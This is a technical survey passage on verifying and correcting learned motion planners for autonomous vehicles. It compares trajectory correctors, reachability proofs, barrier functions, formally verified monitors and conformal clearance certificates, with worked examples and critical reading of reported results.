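The correction took only 20 of the system's 349 milliseconds per plan, with 16 spent building the distance field and 4 on the guidance. Most of the rest went on the large vision-language model that interprets the camera image. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 3.5 metres in the 349 milliseconds before a new trajectory is ready.

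### DriveVer: a second network as corrector

*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the base planner unchanged and adds a 34-million-parameter network after it. The network receives four camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the planner's trajectory. It outputs an estimate p̂ of whether the trajectory needs correcting and a direction û in which to move it.

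The training set covers 14,000 NAVSIM scenes with 16 trajectories each, ranging from bad to good. They come mostly from a library of human driving in other scenes, so a trajectory that was sensible where someone drove it may hit a wall in its new setting. If a trajectory scores above the human average of 94.8, p̂ should be 0, and otherwise 1. The target for û is the direction from the trajectory to the one the human driver took in that scene:

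u = (τ_human − τ)/‖τ_human − τ‖₂.

During driving, if p̂ exceeds 0.75, the car follows τ + 0.5 û. The correction is small. If û has length 1, as its target does, and the coordinates are in metres, no position can move by more than half a metre, and a correction spread evenly over eight positions moves each by about 18 centimetres.

He and colleagues tried it on four base planners:

| Base planner | PDMS | Staying on the road (DAC) | Time to collision | Progress |
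|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 89.0 | 96.2 → 96.8 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 90.3 → 90.9 | 97.8 → 97.8 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 → 91.5 | 98.1 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 → 93.8 | 98.9 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |

The overall score rose every time, but mainly because the cars travelled further. Time to collision worsened slightly for all four planners, and road compliance improved for only two. He et al. describe DriveVer as a safety verifier, but these results support that description only weakly. The strongest support comes from DiffusionDrive, the planner that left the road most often without DriveVer. On the second version of NAVSIM, the share of scenes in which it stayed on the road rose from 95.9 to 96.9 per cent.

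Scoring trajectories before correcting them mattered most for the best planner, DrivoR. When DriveVer corrected every trajectory regardless of p̂, DrivoR's score fell to 93.5, below its score without DriveVer. A version of DriveVer trained to predict the full correction at each waypoint instead of a direction reached 88.3, compared with 89.0 for the standard version. DriveVer takes 80 milliseconds per trajectory on a desktop graphics card, about four times as long as FeaXDrive's map processing and guidance together, although the two teams used different hardware.

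### PILOT and the hard constraint

An earlier system handled the correction as a problem in optimisation. Pulver, Eiras and colleagues (2020), in *PILOT*, started from a slow planner that searches for the trajectory τ with the lowest cost J(τ), which covers comfort and progress, among those that satisfy a list of conditions. One of these is

E(x_k) ∩ ([ℝ² \ B] ∪ S_k) = ∅ for every time step k.

E(x_k) is the area the car covers, B is the drivable surface and S_k is the area other road users cover, so the car must stay on the drivable surface and not overlap with other road users. Like FeaXDrive, the software approximates the car by its corners. A network learns to imitate this planner through DAgger, and a faster optimiser then starts from the network's trajectory and enforces the same conditions.

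In a simulator, PILOT took an average of 0.12 seconds per plan, against 0.87 for the slow planner, and reached nearly the same objective value. Without correction, the network's trajectories often broke the conditions, especially the requirement that the car be physically able to follow the path. Pulver and colleagues also tried training a network with the conditions as penalties in its loss, but this failed on their full set of traffic situations. On an easier set, with at most three stationary vehicles on a straight road, training worked, but the network still violated conditions on collisions, comfort and physical feasibility.

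PILOT's conditions are hard constraints, whereas FeaXDrive's barrier is a soft one that trades road departures against other things. Let z be the distance by which a corner overshoots the edge, and suppose that the network alone would give z = 0.4 metres. A soft method might minimise

(z − 0.4)² + λ max(0, z)²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = 0.4/(1 + λ), which is 4 centimetres for λ = 9 and stays above zero however large λ becomes. A hard constraint minimises the first term subject to z ≤ 0 and gives exactly zero. A margin helps the soft method. If the penalty starts 10 centimetres before the edge, the corner ends up 5 centimetres inside. But had the network's own trajectory overshot by 1.5 metres, the same margin and weight would have left the corner 6 centimetres outside.

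FeaXDrive takes only a limited number of steps towards this minimum, and the network can undo part of the correction at the next denoising step. Departures therefore remain in 2.54 per cent of scenes with guidance, or 1.69 per cent after reinforcement learning. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeGuard*, guide diffusion planners away from other road users. They prove that the final trajectory is safe with probability 1 if the strength of the guidance grows without limit as the noise disappears and several further conditions hold. The proof covers an idealised process in continuous time and, as they point out, does not carry over to their working system, which has a finite number of steps and a learned distance field.

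DriveVer has no constraint of either kind. If it gives an off-road trajectory a p̂ of 0.6, the car drives that trajectory unchanged. If it corrects a trajectory, nothing checks the result.

The hard constraint gives no guarantee when the optimiser fails to find a trajectory that satisfies it. PILOT's optimiser converged on 99.4 per cent of the easier problems and, in the harder set, on 96.8 per cent of those that the slow planner could solve. When the optimiser doesn't converge, the car needs a fallback trajectory, such as a rule-based one like SafetyNet's.

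### When the map is wrong

FeaXDrive and PILOT both keep the car inside the boundary they receive. If the map puts a kerb half a metre too far out, a trajectory with a 30-centimetre margin on the map is 20 centimetres over the real kerb but still satisfies every condition in PILOT's optimiser. If roadworks have closed a lane that is still on the map, S is positive there and FeaXDrive's guidance may even push the car towards it. If the map lacks a real lane, the guidance may move the car away from that lane even though FeaXDrive's network, which uses camera images of the road, may have planned correctly. DriveVer reads no map while driving, so an outdated one cannot directly affect its output, though its training used map-based scores.

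NAVSIM provides little evidence about any of this. It uses the dataset's map to detect road departures, and FeaXDrive's guidance almost certainly uses the same map, an advantage its camera-based rivals did not have. The benchmark also excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. A driver whom the map wrongly showed leaving the road scored zero, so the scenes most likely to expose map errors were excluded.

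### When the base planner changes

FeaXDrive's guidance formula contains no network weights, so it still works after retraining. It also works with a network that predicts noise, because the software can solve the mixing equation for x₀. But the effect of the curvature training is stored in the weights, so developers have to include that training again whenever they retrain. They would also need to recheck the step size and margin, since guidance that suits one network may bend another's trajectories too sharply.

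DriveVer was not trained on any particular planner's trajectories, and He and colleagues present it as an add-on that works without changes to the planner. A developer could probably keep it when the planner is updated, but would have to recalibrate it. He and colleagues recommend smaller corrections for better planners, so a setting that helped the old version could make an improved one worse, as the indiscriminate corrections did with DrivoR. DriveVer also takes its image encoder from DrivoR, so the two may fail to detect the same problems when DriveVer checks that planner.

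PILOT's optimiser enforces its conditions whichever network supplies its starting point, but it would fail more often if a retrained network supplied worse ones. It solved 96.8 per cent of the problems when it started from the network's output and 89.5 per cent when it started from a trajectory of all zeros.

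## SaGe-MP: proving that a learned planner avoids obstacles

PILOT's optimiser can keep a planned trajectory inside the mapped road, but no car follows its plan exactly. The car may start a few centimetres from where the localisation module places it, and gusts or bumps can push it off course. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) proposed SaGe-MP, a method that accounts for all such errors at once, provided they stay within stated limits. They tested the method on simulated robots and a small real one, not on road cars.

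### Reachable sets

A vehicle's forward reachable set at a given time contains every state it could be in at that time, given any starting state and disturbances within the allowed limits. If the set misses every obstacle at every time step, no allowed combination of starting state and disturbances can cause a collision. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that one can also work backward from the collision states and collect every state that could lead to one. A vehicle outside that backward set is safe.

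Exact reachable sets are too hard to compute for nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks, so verification software computes an over-approximation, a larger set guaranteed to contain the true one. If the larger set misses every obstacle, the true set does too. The result is inconclusive if the larger set touches an obstacle, because the overlap may lie outside the true set.

Take a car with 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane. Its offset x from the centre is somewhere between −0.4 and 0.4 metres, and a network with two neurons steers it:

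h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. The output u is the car's sideways movement over the next second. A disturbance w shifts the car by up to 5 centimetres to either side, so the new offset is x + u + w.

Interval arithmetic passes the range through one operation at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.4, so u lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the new offset lies between −0.65 and 0.65. This is within the margin, which proves the first second safe. Repeating the calculation from ±0.65 gives ±1.03, which is outside the margin, so the proof fails.

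The car is safe because the network always outputs −0.5x, which halves the offset every second. Interval arithmetic does not show this because it treats x and u as unrelated, so its bounds include a car that is 0.4 metres too far right and steers further right.

Modern tools keep some of the connection by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. If x lies between −r and r, then max(0, x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5r. Doing the same for h₂ gives

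−0.5x − 0.25r ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25r,

so the new offset is at most 0.75r + 0.05.

| Largest offset, in metres | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| Straight-line bounds | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| True value | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Splitting the starting range also tightens the bound. If the software treats −0.4 to 0 and 0 to 0.4 separately, plain interval arithmetic gives ±0.45 after one second instead of ±0.65.

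### Leaving the planner out of the proof

The slack of 0.25r comes from neurons whose input could be positive or negative. A large network has many of them, slack carries over from each layer to the next, and the widened range goes through the whole network again at every time step. Nath and colleagues computed bounds for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the bounds widened uncontrollably even though the actual trajectories stayed close together. Verification tools can handle a few hundred neurons, while diffusion and similar generative planners often have millions of parameters.

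SaGe-MP therefore treats the planner as a source of suggestions and proves nothing about its network. The planner outputs a reference trajectory p₁, …, p_K, which the software then holds fixed. A second, much smaller network π, the tracking controller, steers the vehicle along it. At step k this network receives only the differences between the vehicle's state x_k and the next N reference points:

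e_k = (p_{k+1} − x_k, …, p_{k+N} − x_k).

The vehicle then moves according to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(e_k), w_k), where f is a model of its physics and w_k is a bounded disturbance. Training penalises tracking error and any breach of the vehicle's limits. Since the controller only has to pull the vehicle back towards a nearby path, 100 neurons or fewer are enough. Nath and colleagues found that larger controllers tracked better and shrank the true reachable set but enlarged the computed one.

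To verify a plan, the software starts from a box of initial states and a box of disturbances. It chains all K steps into one calculation and applies linear bounds to the whole chain, which gives tighter results than bounding each step separately. The plan passes if the computed set of possible states stays in the safe region at every step and ends inside the goal.

SaGe-MP discards plans that fail and stores those that pass in a library with their reachable sets. When the vehicle has to move, the planner proposes a new trajectory and the controller follows the closest one in the library. This replaces an unsafe proposal with a similar plan that has been proven safe, without retraining the planner.

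A larger library gives a closer match to the trajectory the planner proposes. If a fraction p of the planner's outputs is close enough to that trajectory, and all of those can be certified, then ln(1/δ)/p samples are enough to include one with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = 0.1 and 95 per cent probability, that is 30 samples. This result concerns only the closeness of the match and assumes a vehicle without random disturbances, but the safety proof for each stored plan allows for them.

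### Vehicles and running times

| Simulated vehicle | State variables | Length of plan | Neurons in the controller's two hidden layers | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8 + 8 | 101 s |
| Unicycle, learned physics | 4 | 10 s | 8 + 8 | 52 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | 5 s | 8 + 8 | 123 s |
| Same, learned physics | 6 | 5 s | 16 + 16 | 60 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | 5 s | 8 + 8 | 2,153 s |

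Each plan has 100 steps. The unicycle, a point that rolls in the direction it faces, is the closest to a car, but it doesn't model tyre slip. In the versions with learned physics, f is a neural network, so the proof applies to that network's approximation of the vehicle. The starting boxes are small; the three-dimensional quadcopter can start at most 10 centimetres from its assumed position along each axis.

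A car that makes a new decision every tenth of a second cannot wait 101 seconds for a proof. The library makes it possible to do most of the work in advance, because the reachable sets depend on the plan and the controller but not on where the obstacles are. In one planar quadcopter experiment, checking stored sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took 0.12 seconds. However, the obstacles in these experiments did not move, and a library for city streets would need plans for far more situations than one for a room with a single round obstacle.

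For the planar quadcopter, 78.5 per cent of 126 plans from a diffusion planner were safe when flown without feedback, and 94.4 per cent were safe with the tracking controller. With a vision-language model as the planner for the unicycle, only 16 per cent of 50 trials with the controller were safe. SaGe-MP certified 100 per cent safety in both cases by selecting plans that could be certified, so the result does not show that it could make every plan safe.

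### Random simulation and control barrier functions

Simulating the same controllers can easily miss a rare failure. Nath and colleagues ran one planar quadcopter plan a million times with random errors and found seven collisions. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have about an even chance of finding none. SaGe-MP would have rejected the plan immediately because the computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle. The overlap alone could have been a false alarm, but the seven collisions proved that the danger was real.

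Their other comparison was with a learned control barrier function. Such a function B gives every state a number, which is zero or positive only in a region where the vehicle is safe. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, give the condition it must meet. At every state x with B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted control u must satisfy

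∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here f(x) + g(x)u is the rate of change of the state under control u, so the first term is the rate of change of B. The function α is increasing, with α(0) = 0, so B may fall quickly when it is large but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. The vehicle can therefore always stay in the region. If a car can set its speed directly and B is its distance d from a parked truck, then α(B) = 0.5B limits its speed to 0.5d per second, which is 10 m/s at 20 metres and 1 m/s at 2 metres. A safety filter overrides any command that exceeds the limit.

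For complicated vehicles, developers often train a neural network to serve as B. In the unicycle test, a filter that used such a network kept only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs safe. Nath and colleagues attribute the low rate to training that enforces the condition only at sampled states.

Besides checking the condition at sample points, a proof needs a limit on how fast its left-hand side can change between them. Suppose the left-hand side equals 0.2 at samples 10 centimetres apart. If it can change by 10 per metre, it could drop by 0.5 in the 5 centimetres from a sample to the midpoint and reach −0.3, where the vehicle may have no control that keeps it in the region. With a limit of 3 per metre, it could drop by at most 0.15, and the same samples would be enough. In higher dimensions, sampling becomes impractical, since ten values for each of 12 state variables make a trillion combinations.

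Vertovec and colleagues replace the samples with regions that together cover the whole state space. On each region they compute linear bounds for B, its gradient and the vehicle's motion, and they split any region where the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. They verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, while an older solver ran out of time on the same task. Their slowest case took 36 minutes and needed three million regions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact condition for a closely related kind of function, which can show that a candidate is invalid as well as that it is valid. The 46.4 per cent result is therefore for an unverified barrier function, and a verified one would be a fairer comparison for SaGe-MP.

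### One network for yielding and proceeding

Fixing the plan in advance also removes a difficulty that Liu, Huang and colleagues found in a left turn across oncoming traffic (*Physics-Aware Safety-Assured Design of Hierarchical Neural Network based Planner*, 2022). The car is about 60 metres from the junction, travelling at 10.5 m/s. An oncoming vehicle is expected to enter the area where their paths cross after 8 seconds and leave it after 10. The car can clear the area before the other vehicle arrives or wait until it has left, and the right choice switches from one to the other at some distance from the junction.

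Ordinary neural networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed number L times the change in the input. As the starting point moves gradually from where the car proceeds to where it yields, the car's position 8 seconds later also moves gradually, from beyond the crossing area to short of it. For some starting points in between, the car is therefore inside the area when the other vehicle arrives. A larger L narrows this dangerous band of starting points but cannot remove it. It also makes the computed reachable set widen faster, so narrowing the band makes the network harder to verify.

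Liu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and started it from a stretch of road 10 centimetres long. Its reachable set overlapped the danger zone, and when they increased the number of simulated runs, up to a million, they found starting points that actually led into it. A network that always brakes would avoid the problem but would be impractical.

Their solution is a behaviour network that selects one of three motion networks, for stopping, yielding or proceeding. The selection is discontinuous, so the trajectories can separate. The verifier finds which motion networks might be selected from the starting region and computes a reachable set for each. In the left turn it could not rule out any of the three, but all three sets avoided the danger zone. SaGe-MP's library works in a similar way, because each stored plan is safe from its whole starting region and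 a jump between plans does not compromise safety.

The two designs started the left turn from different positions, which slightly weakens that comparison. They had identical starting conditions in a motorway merge in front of or behind a truck. There, the bounds for the single network grew until the analysis stopped early, while the verifier proved that the hierarchical planner could merge with a gap of more than 19.75 metres. In both proofs, however, the behaviour network chose only once. When Liu and colleagues let it choose again during the left turn, the planner still passed verification, but the reachable set was much larger.

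### Faster sets, with and without soundness

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) speeds up the calculation by rearranging it for a graphics card, and the results are still over-approximations, which preserves soundness. Computing 100 steps for six linked quadcopters with 72 state variables took 0.20 seconds. This is fast enough to use during planning, as Shen and Chou did on quadcopters and on robots pushing objects. However, their planner treats an unsafe set as a penalty, which can be outweighed, like FeaXDrive's barrier.

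Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, instead trained a network to predict the reachable set itself. It learned from a million examples computed by a conventional tool for a car model with six state variables, including sideways speed and rate of turn. The network took 0.10 seconds per step, compared with 10.3 seconds for the conventional tool.

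This approximation does not preserve soundness. Fan and colleagues measured recall, the share of the conventional set that the network's set covers, and a sound replacement would need a recall of 1. For a single car's position, average recall was 0.986 after one step and 0.951 after five. If the conventional set is a metre wide and the missing 5 per cent is all on one side, the network's set omits a strip 5 centimetres wide, and the check would miss an obstacle there. The two methods gave the same safety verdict in all 100 tests with one car and all 100 with two. This is encouraging for a fast first screening, but 100 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 3 per cent. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the operator may sometimes be wrong.

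### Proving the monitor instead

The alternative is to prove a safety monitor correct and leave the network unverified, as in the Simplex architecture. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, did this for an off-road vehicle that must reach a given point with a given heading without exceeding a speed limit. They defined sets of safe states and safe actions, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove two theorems. The first is that a safe action always leads from a safe state to another safe state. The second is that every safe state has a safe action available unless the vehicle has already arrived. Together, the theorems cover unlimited time, whereas SaGe-MP's proof covers only the duration of the plan.

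The proof took people several months, but a program then turned it into a short list of inequalities that a computer can check almost instantly. Like SafetyNet's rules, these inequalities do not refer to the network.

The weakness was the vehicle model, which treats the vehicle as a point that can change its steering instantly on flat ground. A neural controller trained in a similarly simple simulator reached more than 99 per cent of its targets in simulation but drove the real vehicle badly. Kopylov and colleagues retrained it in a more accurate simulator, and it then drove well. The retraining did not affect the monitor's proof, but the proof still covered only the simple vehicle model, so they could not use the monitor on the real vehicle.

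Lin, Mitsch and colleagues encountered the same problem with a simulated racing car in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Their proved monitor raised alarms on an L-shaped track where the car was driving well, because its model left out wheel slip and steering corrections. The monitor also measured everything relative to the car and the next waypoint, so it did not account for the edge of the track. They added a short-term reachability check against the track boundary and obstacles, recomputed during driving, and let the fallback controller intervene only when that check failed. On two other tracks, the network alone ran off the road and the combined system stayed on it. The fallback controller has no complete proof. It steers towards a recent safe state that the software finds by sampling, and it may get close to that state without reaching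 it.

### What a change of weights undoes

In SaGe-MP, retraining the planner invalidates none of the stored proofs, because each one covers a fixed plan, the tracking controller and the vehicle model. But the plans in the library may no longer resemble those the new planner produces, in which case the developer would have to sample and certify new ones. Retraining the tracking controller invalidates every reachable set. For the three-dimensional quadcopter, recomputing the sets for five plans one after another would take three hours.

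In the hierarchical planner, a new motion network needs a new reachable set, and a new behaviour network may select motion networks in situations where nobody has checked them. A barrier function must be verified again if its own weights change, but not if only the planner it filters changes. The monitor of Kopylov and colleagues needs no new proof when the controller changes, but it might need one if the tyres or steering change.

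All these proofs take the positions of obstacles as given. A developer can enlarge each obstacle by the maximum detection error, if that maximum can be established after each perception update. As with SafetyNet, this still doesn't cover obstacles that perception misses.

Other drivers' behaviour is harder to bound. Liu and colleagues assume that the oncoming vehicle arrives within the predicted time window, that the window only narrows as the cars approach, and that the truck on the motorway holds its speed. A driver who is expected in 8 seconds but goes 10 per cent faster than predicted arrives 0.7 seconds early, and if that falls outside the window, the proof does not apply. Fan and colleagues let the other vehicle accelerate and steer in any way within preset limits, so they don't have to guess the driver's intentions. But the reachable set then covers more of the road the further ahead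 the verifier predicts, until it can't prove that any position is safe for the car.

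## A statistical certificate of distance from other road users

With conformal prediction, a developer measures how wrong the predicted distances to other road users were on past drives, then subtracts from each new prediction a margin that would have covered most of those errors. The resulting lower bound can fail, but only at a stated rate. Unlike reachability proofs, this method does not need preset limits on other drivers' behaviour.

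### From past errors to a margin

Suppose that the software predicts the smallest gap between the car and any other road user over the next few seconds, and the developer later measures the actual gap. The error is the predicted gap minus the actual one, so a positive error means that the car came closer than expected. The developer collects n such errors, called the calibration data, sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

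k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 5 per cent, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres and the software now predicts a gap of 2.0 metres, the certified gap is 0.8 metres.

This rule assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95 per cent probability of being among the first 95. This guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but larger errors lead to a larger margin.

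Low error rates require a lot of data. If n is below 1/α − 1, then k is larger than n and the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 19 errors in the data for a rate of 5 per cent and 999,999 for a rate of one in a million. With exactly the minimum number, the margin is the largest error in the data.

### The clearance certificate

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) calibrates the clearance of the chosen trajectory, whereas earlier conformal planners mostly calibrated predictions of where other road users would be. The method represents each road user as a rectangle with its own heading. Clearance is the shortest distance between the car's rectangle and any other during a four-second trajectory, checked every tenth of a second. It is negative if the car's rectangle overlaps another.

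When planning, the software uses a simpler lower bound. It computes one gap along the car's length and one across its width, and takes the larger:

h = max(h_s, h_d), where h_r = |Δp · e_r| − R_A,r − R_B,r.

Here Δp is the displacement between the two centres, e_r is a unit vector along the car (r = s) or across it (r = d), and R_A,r and R_B,r are the distances that the two rectangles extend from their centres in that direction. If two parallel cars, each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, have centres 10 metres apart lengthwise and 3 metres apart sideways, the gaps are 10 − 5 = 5 metres and 3 − 2 = 1 metre. So h is 5 metres, while the true clearance, measured from corner to corner, is √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 metres. The barrier function in the paper's title is a smoothed version of h that never exceeds h, so any lower bound on the barrier function is also a lower bound on the true clearance.

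The clearance also depends on where the other road users will go. The software can use a single predicted future, or it can sample many futures and average the clearance over the worst of them, a measure called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If three of ten sampled futures give clearances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres and the other seven give more than 2 metres, the CVaR over the worst 30 per cent is 0.6 metres.

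Choosing between trajectories distorts the errors. Suppose two candidates both have a true clearance of 1 metre, and each prediction is independently half a metre too high or too low with equal probability. A planner that picks the larger predicted clearance gets an overestimate three times out of four. Chang and Ahmed therefore run the whole procedure, including the choice, on every calibration case and use only the error of the chosen trajectory.

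They also calibrate by driving session, using only the largest error from each. Planning moments half a second apart involve the same pedestrians and the same parked lorry, so a thousand moments from one drive contain far less information than a thousand from separate drives. With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting margin covers every planning moment in a new session.

### Results on nuPlan

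Chang and Ahmed used 300 nuPlan sessions, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and split them at random into 150 for calibration and 150 for testing. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed generated 15 candidate trajectories for each case. The predictor handled at most 12 road users, but the actual clearance included everyone in the recording, so leaving someone out of the prediction could cause a measurable error. A trajectory received a certificate if its predicted clearance was at least as large as the margin.

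| Clearance estimate | Accepted error rate | Margin | Bound held | Trajectories with a certificate | Certificate issued, but rectangles overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single future | 10% | 1.43 m | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.7% |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.0% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10% | 0.03 m | 96.7% | 87.3% | 2.0% |
| Single future | 5% | 3.66 m | 96.7% | 40.7% | 0.7% |
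| CVaR, worst 30% | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5% | 0.24 m | 97.3% | 84.0% | 1.3% |

In every row, the bound held more often than its target, and the methods differed mainly in how many trajectories they certified. With a single predicted future, the software subtracts the same 1.43 metres everywhere, so a trajectory with a predicted clearance of 1.4 metres fails even on a quiet street. CVaR lowers the estimate most where the sampled futures disagree, which leaves little for the margin to correct. The overlaps in the last column amount to one to three sessions out of 150, too few to rank the methods.

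Each session contributed only one planning moment, so the experiment did not test the rule of taking a session's largest error. A margin for a whole drive would probably be larger. The car also never drove the chosen trajectories. Chang and Ahmed compared them with recorded traffic, which had reacted to the car that made the recording. Because PDM-Closed is rule-based, the margins may not carry over to a learned planner.

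In a separate study, Chang and Ahmed calibrated and tested within each city, using 50 sessions for each step. At an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, the single-future margin was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore, where only 60 per cent of trajectories received a certificate. With 50 sessions, the margin is the fifth-largest error, so a few difficult scenes could explain the difference. The margins for CVaR over the worst 10 per cent stayed between 0.02 and 0.24 metres. They did not test one city's margin in another.

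They also ran a closed-loop trial on 50 scenarios. The software kept PDM-Closed's choice if its predicted clearance was zero or more, and otherwise switched to the highest-scoring alternative that passed the same test. If no candidate passed, the car drove PDM-Closed's original choice. The software kept the original choice in 93 per cent of 5,409 decisions. The smallest clearance in a scenario averaged 1.24 metres, compared with 1.22 for PDM-Closed alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The collision results did not change, and the nuPlan score fell slightly, from 0.944 to 0.940. The guarantee does not apply to this trial because it used no conformal margin. At most, the trial shows that such a check need not disrupt the planner much.

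### An average over scenes

The error rate is an average over all scenes. If another car cuts in during one scene in twenty, a 95 per cent certificate can fail in every one of those scenes and still meet its target.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, with a monitor that judges from a camera image whether a planned trajectory will end in a collision. They tested it with two vision-language models in a driving simulator, aiming to catch 90 per cent of the trajectories that led to collisions. When they calibrated safe and unsafe trajectories together, using a single conformal correction, the monitor caught 71 per cent with one model and 67 per cent with the other. Calibrating the unsafe trajectories separately raised these figures to 90 and 88 per cent, but the monitor then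 raised false alarms on 52 and 45 per cent of the safe ones. Separate calibration works only for categories chosen in advance. As Marques and colleagues note, no method can guarantee the rate for every scene from finite data without further assumptions.

The guarantee limits the share of all sessions in which the software issues a certificate and the car then comes too close, so the failure rate among certified trajectories can be higher than the accepted error rate. If 20 per cent of trajectories receive a certificate at an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, half of those certificates could be wrong. In the nuPlan test, the single-future estimate at 5 per cent certified 40.7 per cent of trajectories, so the guarantee would allow about 12 per cent of those certificates to be wrong. For CVaR at 10 per cent, the figure is about 11 per cent. The stricter 5 per cent target therefore did not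 make an individual certificate more trustworthy.

Luck in the calibration data matters too. With 99 errors and a 95 per cent target, the true success rate of a particular margin will usually be somewhere between 91 and 98 per cent. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, repeatedly drew calibration sets of 1,000 vehicle movements from nuScenes, another driving dataset. The ordinary conformal margin reached its 90 per cent target for only 55 per cent of the sets. A slightly higher rank raised this to 89 per cent and increased the average margin only from 24.0 to 24.8 metres, which seems a good trade. (The margins are so large because the predictor assumed constant speed and heading for six seconds.)

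### A new city or a retrained planner

Exchangeability fails if new drives differ systematically from the calibration drives. Suppose every error is 50 per cent larger in a new city. The 1.2-metre margin then covers only errors that would have been below 0.8 metres in the old city. If 12 of the 99 calibration errors were above 0.8 metres, the bound will fail about 12 per cent of the time instead of 5, and the developer will not be able to tell from the calculation.

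Long and colleagues found that switching between Boston and Singapore barely changed the constant-speed predictor's 90th-percentile error, which was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. The manoeuvre mattered much more. When they calibrated the margin on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning ones, it covered 66.9 per cent of cases instead of 90.

A learned planner can be more sensitive to the city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, trained only on Boston data. Its average trajectory error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. These figures are a good reason not to reuse a Boston margin in Singapore, although they do not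 measure errors in predicted clearance.

Retraining can break exchangeability even when the streets have not changed. Chang and Ahmed's guarantee requires the developer to fix the whole procedure before calibration, including how the planner generates candidates and chooses between them. A retrained planner selects different trajectories, which have different errors. Even when choosing from PDM-Closed's own 15 candidates, Chang and Ahmed's selection rule picked a different one from PDM-Closed in about 90 per cent of cases. A retrained planner also reaches different states. If it follows other cars more closely, for example, it will more often have to predict short gaps behind braking cars.

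*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in one dimension. A position x must stay at or above zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the control works backwards. The old controller always applies a negative u, which in reality moves x away from zero, so every calibration run is safe. The new controller uses the model error from those runs as its safety margin. Near zero, the margin makes it apply a large positive u, which would move x to safety in the model but actually pushes it below zero. A larger margin makes this worse.

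### Margins that adapt during driving

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the error rate used to set the margin. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the update as

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest bound failed and 0 if it held, and λ is a step size. A failure lowers αₜ, which widens the next margin.

The same idea can adjust a margin q in metres directly, by replacing q with q + λ(errₜ − α). With α = 5 per cent and λ = 0.1 metres, a failure adds 9.5 centimetres and a success removes 0.5. It takes 19 successes to cancel one failure, so the margin stays level only if about one bound in twenty fails. This argument does not need exchangeability. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) uses a similar rule to adjust the acceleration that a flying robot assumes nearby obstacles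 are capable of. The proof limits the average failure rate over a long run, with an allowance for each time the assumed acceleration reaches its preset maximum.

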